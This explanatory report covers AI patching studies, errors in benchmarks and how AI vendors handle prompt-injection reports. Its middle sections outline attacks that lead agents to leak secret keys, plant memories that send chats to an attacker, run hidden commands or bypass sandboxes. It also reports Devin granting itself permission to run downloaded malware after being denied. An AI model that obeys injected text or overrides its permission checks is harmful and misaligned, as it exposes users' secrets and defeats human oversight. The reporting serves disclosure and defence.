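1Password revised its announcement and paper on 26 October but did not change the main percentages. The paper's new title limits the claim to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", and 1Password now stresses in the announcement that some prompts contained errors. It concedes that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce", and says the effect of stronger verification would be useful to study next. According to a note, Hoodlet is an author of the original paper but not of the updates.

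The revision also describes the team's expectations differently. In an earlier copy of the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected the models to fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The revised announcement says they had expected a success rate above 67%. The results confirm the first prediction and refute the second. The team could have held both expectations only if it expected a success rate between 67% and 70%. Publishing a prediction before the experiment would have removed the doubt about what the team expected.

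The study gave 1Password's new research unit its first publicity, and the unit's web page shows the results next to links to 1Password's products. So the company benefits from a striking number, though less directly than a firm that sells patching tools would.

Trail of Bits has a more direct interest in the dispute, because it was defending its own work and that of its partner, OpenAI. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership in which the firm's engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix bugs in open-source software. In the first week they proposed 64 code changes and reported 51 issues across 19 projects. 1Password tested two models, one of them OpenAI's, and its paper also criticised two patches from Patch the Planet.

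Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the three authors worked at Trail of Bits before joining 1Password. Hussain, also a former Trail of Bits employee, called for a correction or retraction. The three authors write that very little earlier work exists on the subject, and they cite 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. They leave out AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark from Meta, and use the phrase "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. These are good reasons to trust the authors less, but they don't show that the percentages are wrong. Hussain doesn't offer a better estimate and argues that a critic doesn't need one.

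### Wrong answers in two benchmarks

A benchmark can mislead, as 1Password's answer for Copy Fail did, if its answer key contains errors. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released on 18 February 2026, tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits such contracts, examined part of the collection and concluded that at least four vulnerabilities labelled high severity don't exist.

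In one of the four, an attacker supposedly drains an account by making a subtraction go below zero, so that the result wraps round to a very large number. But the contract's version of the programming language cancels any transaction in which this happens. Anyone who knows the language can check this, because the benchmark and the contract are both public.

OpenZeppelin says that four such errors are enough to reorder a ranking. That could be true for models with close scores, but if every vulnerability counts equally, four out of 120 can change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points. The rest of the collection may contain more errors. OpenZeppelin doesn't say how many entries it reviewed, so an error rate can't be calculated from these four.

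OpenZeppelin's other objection, that the models may have seen the answers in training, could affect scores more. Most of the vulnerabilities come from public audits of 2024 and 2025, and the best models' training data ended between May and August 2025. OpenZeppelin shows that this was possible but not that it raised the scores. Comparing the models' results on older and newer audits could test whether it did, but someone would first have to correct the newer entries, where OpenZeppelin found all four errors. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells audits and was preparing its own AI security service.

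CVE-Bench had the opposite problem, because some of its tests rejected correct fixes. giovannigatti (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, gave five models 20 vulnerabilities from Python projects, each with three different prompts. A model succeeded if its patch passed hidden security tests and did not break existing functions. Claude Sonnet had written most of these tests from the maintainers' fixes, and giovannigatti checked that each test failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the fixed code. This check could not show whether a test would also accept a different, equally good fix.

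Five tests turned out to reject such repairs. The correction of 28 May gave each model two to four more successes in its 60 runs, raising its score by 3 to 7 percentage points. The best model, GPT-5.5, now has 30 successes (50%), and the order of the models did not change. The author reported that all four comparisons between the larger and smaller OpenAI models and their rivals from the company Poolside had become statistically significant.

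The evidence for that last conclusion is weaker than the published p-values suggest. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks that the Poolside model failed, and the Poolside model solved five that GPT-5.5 failed. The published p-value of 0.015 is the chance of a result at least this lopsided in GPT-5.5's favour if the two models were equally good. The usual test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value. Doubling all four published values gives about 0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, so only two fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 60 tasks are also 20 vulnerabilities with three prompts each, so they provide less independent evidence than the calculation assumes.

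### Would maintainers accept patches that pass the tests?

Even an error-free test covers only part of what maintainers want. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the set reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

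The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score a model could reasonably reach. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for poor style and others for not solving the problem or for breaking other code.

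The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. Their true approval rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 54% and 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. METR also stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the patches were for ordinary bugs, so the result can't give a rate for security patches by current models.

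But 1Password's study has no human figure comparable to the 68%. Experienced maintainers reject a good share of human work that their own projects had accepted, so 100% is not a fair benchmark for the 26%, though readers naturally use it. The first human fix for Copy Fail contained an error. 1Password's paper discusses another human fix with an error, which the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, wrote in place of a patch from Trail of Bits. Two cases can't establish a human success rate, but they suggest that it is well below 100% for flaws this difficult.

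### Defences that failed a second test

The studies above had errors of a few points or needed a narrower conclusion. Defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, have held up far less well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences and broke most of them with attack success rates above 90%, where most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. The retest included authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models that need such defences.

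### What made the checks possible

1Password released its software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded. This let Trail of Bits count blocked exploits, and it lets anyone find the 248 faulty Linux patches by comparing them with the corrected fix. Anyone can also recalculate the statistical significance of the CVE-Bench results because the author published the number of tasks each model won. Anthropic released too little about its April tests of Mythos for outsiders to re-analyse them.

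Released patches can't show what a model would have done under better conditions, but new runs to test this are affordable. At 1Password's average costs of $2.11 per attempt for GPT-5.5 and $2.81 for Opus 4.8, repeating all 6,480 attempts would cost about $16,000, though higher reasoning settings would cost more. Checking the patches by hand would be much more work than running the models.

Few studies have received this much scrutiny, and surveys suggest that many others have similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz and colleagues, 2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one in every paper. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present in them. A pitfall doesn't necessarily make a result wrong, so the survey doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change if the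 pitfalls were corrected.

An attempt to repeat studies in the neighbouring field of software engineering had even less success. Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, began with 86 papers from two leading conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and had released data or code, but only five had released enough to attempt a replication. The team could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five.

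## What do AI companies do when the flaw is in their own agent?

In most of the well-documented cases, the company fixed or reduced the flaw after a researcher showed that it leaked secrets or ran an attacker's commands. Companies were less reliable about telling their users. Some called the flaw a known limitation, some stopped answering, and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, called the research fake. These cases can't show how common each response is, because researchers choose which cases to publish and have more reason to write about a company that ignored them.

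### What the vendors' policies cover

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. For each vendor, they checked the web, bug bounty platforms (which offer rewards for valid reports) and a standard contact file that many websites carry. Their data run to August 2025.

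Of the 264 vendors studied, 168 (64%) had a reporting channel. About 40% of all the vendors paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that build AI models, 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no reporting channel.

| Profile | Vendors | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
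| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Covers AI flaws or names another place to report them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accepts reports but doesn't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Refuses AI reports (7 vendors) or doesn't exist (96 vendors) |

The last profile's name is misleading because only seven of its 103 vendors refuse reports about AI. The profiles also imply that 53 vendors (46 plus 7) mention AI in their policies, five more than the 48 counted elsewhere in the paper. The 18% might therefore be 20%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

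Whether a policy covers a flaw depends a good deal on how the policy describes it. Piao and colleagues found that 29 of 32 mentions (91%) of AI flaws described by their effect, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of 14 mentions, and jailbreaking in three of 11. One attack can fit several of these descriptions, so researchers have good reason to demonstrate the damage an injection causes as well as the injection itself.

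In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, told OpenAI that an attacker could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety rather than security, according to his blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (Embrace The Red, 2024). A month later he showed that a planted memory could keep sending a user's conversations to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September.

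A company's policy doesn't reliably predict how it will handle an individual report. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy didn't mention AI. Amazon is among the proactive vendors, but when Rehberger reported a flaw in one of its agents in July 2025, AI products were not yet in scope on the reporting platform of AWS, its cloud division. AWS took a few days to add them.

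Most reports of a flaw end in one of five ways. The vendor may fix the flaw and tell users, or fix it without an advisory, a CVE or a release note that mentions security. It may accept that the attack works but say that the agent is behaving as intended and the product is not at fault. It may deny the finding. Or it may never give the researcher an answer, sometimes after acknowledging the report. Vendors also change their responses, and some give two at once.

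### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It worked on three agents that help run software projects on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

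On GitHub, a stranger can usually propose a change to a project or open an issue, a message that describes a problem. Many projects have an AI agent read these texts automatically and give it the secret keys it needs for its work. Guan wrote instructions into the texts, and the agents followed them and posted the keys where an attacker could read them. The Copilot agent started only when someone assigned it the issue, but that person couldn't see the instructions in GitHub's normal view.

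| Vendor | First response | Reward | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted, rated critical | $100, November 2025 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Google | Accepted | $1,337, undated | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | Closed as a known issue | $500, March 2026 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

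Anthropic had received the report in October 2025. None of the three had published an advisory or assigned a CVE when the attack became public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. (The article calls Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan's post gives the amount.)

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 but also said that the tool, a security reviewer that reads proposed changes, "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It acknowledged that the flaw was severe but left the project that installed the tool responsible for preventing the damage. That position would be easier to defend if the tool were meant only for trusted text, but a security reviewer is most useful when the changes come from strangers.

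GitHub first said that it couldn't reproduce the problem and that the problem posed no significant risk. Guan replied by pointing to a filter in GitHub's own code that was meant to keep secret keys away from the commands the agent runs. GitHub had written the filter to prevent this leak, so it was hard to argue that the leak was harmless, and GitHub reopened the report. It still described the cause as a known architectural limitation and presented the $500 as thanks for a report that had started useful internal discussions.

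The changes may not have removed the underlying problem. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that Google's agent has the same tools as before, and that Anthropic blocked one command when it should have allowed only those a reviewer needs. Other commands can reveal the same information. Guan did not try a complete attack on Anthropic's repaired version, so this criticism is based on the design rather than a test.

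The 9.4 score also doesn't show how many projects were at risk. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when a change comes from an outsider's copy of the code, but projects can override this. Guan says some do, but doesn't estimate how many.

#### CVEs in 2026

In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented related attacks in which one malicious GitHub issue could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations. Anthropic issued several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

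This was less of a change for Anthropic than it may seem, because it already had CVEs for flaws in Claude Code, its main coding agent. Two came from the security firm Check Point, and *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes the firm's close cooperation with Anthropic. Anthropic apparently treated the GitHub review tool differently, perhaps because its documentation now warned users about untrusted text.

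AWS more clearly changed how it treats prompt injection flaws. In August 2025 it refused CVEs for such flaws in its coding agent, Amazon Q. A year later it published CVE-2026-18655 for another of its AI tools and put "via Prompt Injection" in the title of the bulletin (AWS's *Broker Credential and OAuth Token Disclosure* (2026)). That flaw could have let an attacker send a customer's login details to a server of their choice.

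### Rehberger's August 2025 series

Rehberger published almost one post a day in August 2025 on flaws in more than a dozen AI products. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, several of them about the same product. The table covers seven products.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | Fixed at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26 May 2025 | Fixed in 11 days, CVE | Yes |
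| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | Before August 2025 | Fixed, CVE | Yes |
| Amp | Before August 2025 | Fixed three flaws | Yes |
| Amazon Q (AWS) | From 4 July 2025 | Fixed three flaws, refused at least two CVEs | Yes |
| Kiro (AWS) | Before August 2025 | Fixed on 1 August | Yes |
| Jules (Google) | 26 May 2025 | Had accepted the underlying flaw in 2024 | No |
| Devin (Cognition) | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then unanswered | No |

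Vendors had fixed the flaws in five of the seven products, but that isn't the rate for the whole series. In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reviewed the first 15 posts and found that an "alarming number" of flaws were still unfixed 90 or 120 days after the report. He thought that most of these would be hard to fix without making the product much less useful. The series can't show what share of agents are vulnerable, since Rehberger wrote about attacks that worked.

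Anthropic's handling of Claude Code comes closest to the normal routine. The flaw let injected instructions send data out through commands that Claude Code ran without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw high severity and fixed it by 6 June. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), appeared only on 16 August, 71 days after the fix and five days after Rehberger's post. Most users were safe by then because the program updates itself.

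Google's record on Jules is harder to judge. An attacker can hide instructions in invisible characters, which Google's Gemini models still read. Rehberger reported this weakness in Gemini in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. His *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, shows the attack still working almost 18 months later. Google had been slow to fix the model, but Rehberger's separate report about Jules was only 81 days old, and companies customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw.

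Cognition acknowledged the reports about Devin within days and then ignored questions about a fix for four months. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how Devin followed a link from a GitHub issue and downloaded malware. When Devin's first attempt to run the file was denied, it gave itself permission and ran it. Cognition did have a reporting channel. Its page *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) asked researchers to email proof of a flaw and steps to reproduce it, so a count like the one by Piao and colleagues would include Cognition among the vendors with a channel.

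#### What vendors have fixed since

On 7 October 2025 AWS published an advisory on Rehberger's findings about Amazon Q and Kiro, although it had told him in August that it would not publish one for at least one of the flaws. The advisory, *Prompt Injection Issues in Kiro and Q IDE plugins* (2025), gives the dates of the fixes and acknowledges Rehberger's blog and two other finders, but contains no CVE. It also lists Kiro version 0.1.42 as both affected and fixed, so users could not tell from it whether that version was safe.

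Public evidence suggests that Devin's design hasn't changed. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* says that Devin still runs code and browses the web without asking for approval of each action, which is the condition Rehberger exploited. This undated rating comes from a firm that sells AI security services, and it doesn't show whether Rehberger's particular attacks still work.

Rehberger also wrote four posts about Windsurf, another code editor with an agent, and other researchers had trouble getting answers from its maker. HiddenLayer (2025) told the company on 1 August 2025 that the agent could leak a secret from a project's files even with automatic execution switched off. It had received no response when it published on 17 October. The security firm Tenable (2025) suggested a solution to Windsurf in September and sent two reminders before its publication date, but its timeline shows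 no reply. Because the two firms reported independently, a lost email is an unlikely explanation for the silence. In *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, Adversa AI still describes tools that act without the user's approval.

A company can also stop responding after a flaw has been reproduced. *Cursor 0day*, by the AI security firm Mindgard, describes a report that Cursor's automated system lost. After Mindgard reached Cursor's head of security, it submitted the report again through HackerOne, which closed it as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard heard nothing more and published.

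GitHub, OpenAI and HackerOne all reconsidered reports they had first closed, so a rejection is weak evidence that a report is wrong, as it is at curl and Node.js.

### Fixed, but not announced

One example of a silent fix involves Amazon Q, which normally asked the developer before running a command. It didn't ask about commands that AWS had classed as harmless because they only read information, but one of these could also start other programs. A malicious comment in a source file could therefore make the agent run anything the attacker wanted when a developer asked it to explain the file.

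Rehberger reported this flaw on 4 July 2025, and AWS fixed it in 13 days. AWS then asked him to delay publication so that it could assign a CVE, but decided about a month after the fix not to assign one, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*. He had to compare versions of the program to work out what AWS had changed. The later bulletin reached users 82 days after the fix. Until then, security teams had no official notice to act on if they wanted to check whether someone had used the flaw against them.

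Anthropic's fix to a Claude Code sandbox is more disputed. The sandbox is supposed to stop the agent from connecting to internet addresses the user hasn't approved, but Guan found a way around it. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, he accuses Anthropic of fixing the flaw silently. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the problem before his report arrived. The fix was visible in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and reached users on 31 March, more than five months after the sandbox became generally available with the flaw. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that Anthropic assigned no CVE and didn't mention the flaw in its release notes.

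Anthropic's reply doesn't explain why users weren't told about the flaw, though it may settle who found it first. Public code is a poor substitute for a notice because attackers who watch the repository can recognise a security fix and work out the flaw, while most users never read the code. Users who had turned off automatic updates had no particular reason to install this version.

Outsiders often can't check a fix to a hosted service. Noma Security told Google in June 2025 about a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that could leak a company's documents, and the two companies had resolved it by November. Google did not publish the technical details of the fix, according to SC Media. Noma could repeat its own attack to confirm that it failed, but nobody outside Google could inspect the fix to see whether a related attack might still work.

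### Perplexity calls a finding fake

SquareX, which sells browser security software, reported in November 2025 that Perplexity's Comet browser contained two extensions that users could neither see nor switch off. One of them could run any command on the user's computer and, according to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, could do so without the user's explicit permission. The function was part of Comet's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other programs.

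Only pages on Perplexity's own website could reach the function. An attacker would therefore have to compromise that website, intercept the connection to it or impersonate one of the extensions. For its demonstration, SquareX installed a fake extension by hand and used it to start ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Perplexity called the report "entirely false" in a written statement to TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*). It objected that a person in the video had manually switched on developer mode and loaded malicious software. It also said that Comet asks for consent when a user installs a local MCP program and again before each command from the AI.

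SquareX replied that it had never claimed the AI installed the fake extension. It said it had used the extension to avoid breaking into Perplexity's systems, and that an attack through the website would require less from the user. The researchers also said that they had installed no MCP program and that Comet had never asked for permission. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* quotes both sides at length.

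Perplexity's point about developer mode concerns how difficult the attack is. It doesn't show that the function was missing or that users were asked for permission before it ran, and Perplexity said that Comet used the function to run local MCP programs. The consent Perplexity describes applies when a user installs such a program, but SquareX says its attack bypassed that step. Anyone with the old version could test this by calling the function on a fresh installation and seeing whether a permission prompt appears.

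SquareX says three outside researchers repeated its attack, though TechRadar doesn't name them. After SquareX published on 19 November, Perplexity disabled the function without announcing it, and the same demonstration then produced the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity admitted the change and attributed it to "abundance of caution". The change fits SquareX's account of what the browser could do, but a company might also disable a safe function while facing public criticism.

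Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security firm, said that the demonstrated attack had to clear "a significant bar" and was no cause for panic (Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*). That seems about right, because SquareX has good support for its claim that Comet had an unusual and poorly documented power over the user's computer, but much less for the suggestion that ordinary users were in immediate danger. The report did lead Perplexity to change its product, so calling it "entirely false" goes too far.

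The two companies also disagree about whether Perplexity responded to the report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says it received a link to an online document that it couldn't open, and that SquareX ignored its request for access, as SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports. Neither company seems to have published the emails that would show who is right. Either way, SquareX waited only 15 days before publishing, which is a short time if Perplexity might not have read the report.

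### Why vendors refuse a CVE

#### The user gave permission

Vendors often point out that the victim agreed to something. AWS says in its October bulletin that the attacks on Amazon Q required an open chat and intentional access to a malicious file. But developers routinely open files that other people wrote, and someone who asks an agent to explain a file hasn't agreed to run commands hidden in it. Amazon Q had a confirmation step to get that agreement, and the attack avoided it.

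The same disagreement returned in June 2026 with another flaw in Amazon Q. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AWS assigned it CVE-2026-12957 but noted that the user first had to mark the project folder as trusted. Wiz, the security firm that reported the flaw, replied that users saw no separate prompt about the MCP programs the folder would start. Consent is a good defence only if users can tell what they are agreeing to. The fix added a separate prompt, so AWS evidently decided that the old one was not enough.

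Perplexity's version of this argument is stronger, because turning on developer mode and installing an unknown extension is a deliberate and unusual act. But the argument applies only to that one route into the browser.

#### The attack crosses no security boundary

AWS told Rehberger that his first Amazon Q finding "first requires system compromise", and he wrote that he didn't know what this meant. AWS may have reasoned that the attacker must already have placed a file on the victim's computer. But traditional vulnerabilities often work through a malicious file too, and opening one doesn't normally mean the attacker already controls the computer.

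A more general argument is that a language model can't reliably separate information from instructions, so an agent that follows text in a file is behaving as expected. In the study by Piao and colleagues, seven vendors excluded some AI flaws as expected behaviour, and eight excluded some because the security impact was too small.

Researchers argue that a flaw should be judged by its outcome rather than its mechanism. A stolen key is equally useful to an attacker whether it came from a memory error or a prompt injection. Most policies that describe flaws by their effect already follow this principle. It also allows exclusions, since an injection that only makes a chatbot give a silly answer need not count as a security flaw.

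One possible rule is to assign a CVE whenever an attack defeats a protection that the vendor built, such as Amazon Q's confirmation step or GitHub's filter. This would cover many of the disputed cases and require little judgement. But it would be generous to Devin, which let the agent run downloaded programs without approval, because the rule would never apply to a vendor that built no protections. A fair rule would also consider what a customer can reasonably expect from the product.

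#### Users have nothing to install

A vendor that fixes a flaw on its own servers can argue under the CVE rules that nobody else needs to act. The same argument partly applies to programs that update themselves, such as Claude Code.

The argument doesn't fit Claude Code Security Review or Gemini CLI Action well, because projects add these tools to their automated workflows and can stay on an old version. The Next Web points out that scanners won't flag that version if the flaw has no CVE. Even users of a hosted service may have to replace stolen keys and search their records for signs of an attack after the vendor fixes its servers. A dated public notice would alert them to this without a CVE.

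#### The flaw can't be fully repaired

OpenAI has argued that problems in a model itself are unsuited to bug bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Vendors can retrain a model to resist more attacks, but they can't promise that it will resist the next one. This also creates a problem for catalogue entries, which usually name the version that contains the fix. Users of Anthropic's review tool could take that to mean that prompt injection no longer works.

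But vendors can limit what an agent can do after an injection. They can give it fewer tools, keep secret keys out of its reach and require approval for dangerous commands. AWS added an approval requirement and could name the version that introduced it. When a vendor has only made an attack harder, it could say so in an advisory and describe what an attacker can still do.

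## How long do fixes take, and do findings stay secret until then?

Fixes for two of the best-documented flaws that AI tools found in 2026 were released about six and ten weeks after the flaws were first reported. Many other flaws take longer to fix, and some fixes never reach a released version. Findings are also harder to keep secret now, because several people with similar tools can find the same flaw within weeks. The most serious flaw, in the programming language PHP, stayed secret for about two months, until the last days before the fix.

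### From discovery to installation

A flaw can harm users until they install the fix. The finder takes time to report the flaw, the maintainer takes time to write a fix and then to release it, and users take time to install it.

Finders rarely publish how long they hold a flaw before reporting it, but published dates sometimes set an upper limit. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July and reported a critical flaw on 11 August, so it held the finding for at most 12 days. Anthropic's totals show thousands of confirmed Glasswing flaws that it had not yet reported in November, but not how long it had held each one.

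Companies and projects publish the time from report to fix more often than any other interval. For curl's password leak, it was 41 days, including the release. Averages of this time can mislead because they leave out flaws that nobody has fixed. A vendor that fixes half its flaws in ten days and ignores the rest can truthfully report an average of ten days. The reports about Devin that Cognition left unanswered would not count in such an average. A better measure is the share of reports that have a fix after a given time. At most 26% of Glasswing's first 1,596 reports had one after 96 days, so the typical report waited more than three months.

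Reports spend part of that time waiting in a queue. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that PHP's team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October, closed 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, and still had a backlog. (If each CVE came from one report, the team accepted about 12% of the reports it resolved, close to curl's 15%.) Some projects then wait for a CVE number, because GitHub takes weeks to review some advisories. PHP avoids that delay by assigning its own numbers.

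#### Fixes that never reach a release

A fix in a project's public code protects hardly anyone until it is released. By mid-November, the MDASH projects had fixed 55 flaws but had released fixes for only 14 of them.

Sometimes a fix never reaches the versions people actually run. Most projects write new code on a main branch and copy important fixes from there into those versions, which programmers call backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security, a cloud security firm, searched for security fixes that maintainers had made on the main branch but never copied. He says in an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The note attached to the change often cited the security advisory's number, which is how he found the most severe cases, and an attacker can search for the same numbers.

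Nisimi blames manual routines. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to neglect the automation that would copy fixes to those versions. Some projects have a label for changes that need backporting but don't use it.

He says his scans returned thousands of results, but the experience of curl and Glasswing suggests that maintainers would recognise far fewer of these raw results as vulnerabilities. A project may also have left an old version unpatched because that version never contained the flawed code. Still, a dashboard that marks a flaw as patched when the main branch changes will overcount fixes, because users will still have some of those flaws.

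### PHP, August to November 2026

PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. In the worst of the flaws, a request that used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server with default settings, an attacker could use this to run code without logging in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
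| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory problem |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers can exploit it |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | First attempts at exploitation |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers circulate online, and a video by Calif leaks details |
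| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, and mass attacks begin soon afterwards |
| 23 October | Another critical PHP flaw becomes public without a fix |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

The fix came 71 days after the first report and 58 days after Wiz's, both within the customary 90 days. The work was difficult because the flaw was in code that nearly every request uses.

But the PHP project had known of the underlying problem since 2024. Its security team developed several competing fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server or forced changes on many outside developers. The team needed consensus to choose one and couldn't reach it. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the problem, so other work came first. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

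AI contributed more by showing that the memory problem was dangerous than by finding it. A human had noticed the problem two years earlier, while repairing a defect from an ordinary audit, although *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's own account, states in its subtitle that AI "uncovers" the vulnerabilities. Wiz's researchers had to chain several flaws together and adjust the attack to each target's memory layout, and they say AI models let them build working attacks on several applications within hours. The repair had already become PHP's top priority on 11 August, when Calif reported that an attacker could use the memory problem to run code. This suggests that a stalled repair can restart when someone shows that the flaw is exploitable.

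#### How the secret got out

Many organisations had to know about the flaws before the release. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of joint work with maintainers, researchers and security providers, and Wiz thanks Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and several other companies for preparing protections. Those protections could shield customers who were unable to update at once, but each additional partner made a leak more likely.

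PHP planned to release the fix for two flaws on 22 October. When the CVE numbers began to circulate on the afternoon of the 20th, it moved the release forward by a day. It could not release the fix sooner because it was still being packaged. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reproduces the public notice, in which PHP rated the severity of both flaws at 9.2 out of 10 and reserved the right to release the fix even earlier if details became public.

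Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports two further breaches. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Then Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages and had received the fix in advance, published versions containing it before PHP did. Attackers could compare those with the old versions to find the flaw, while most users still had no fix to install. Chainguard didn't answer Greig's questions.

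The leaks don't explain the earliest attempted attacks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers circulated. Somebody may have passed on the secret privately or found the flaw independently. The attempts also may not have succeeded. The PHP Foundation saw several supposed exploits appear online on the evening of 20 October and identified none that worked.

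#### After the release

Wiz wrote on the day of the release that PHP's patch fixed the problem "at its core" and removed all variants, but this was disproved four weeks later. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the seven critical flaws PHP repaired on 19 November was an incomplete fix from October. Another flaw, in the code that tracks upload progress, had by then been public for 27 days. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) gives its history. A large security release draws both researchers and attackers to the surrounding code.

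Nobody can measure directly how quickly users installed the October fix. Greig cites a scan by VirusTotal that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) showed a version so old that the PHP project no longer repairs it, and only 85,000 showed one of the newest versions available before the emergency release. The 15% is a minimum because many servers hide their version, though an old version number doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch, however quickly the maintainers release one.

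### Do embargoes still protect users?

An embargo is based on the assumption that attackers don't know about the flaw yet. In spring 2026, maintainers on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, began to doubt this for flaws found with AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux. Lang had seen several independent groups, all using language models, report the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

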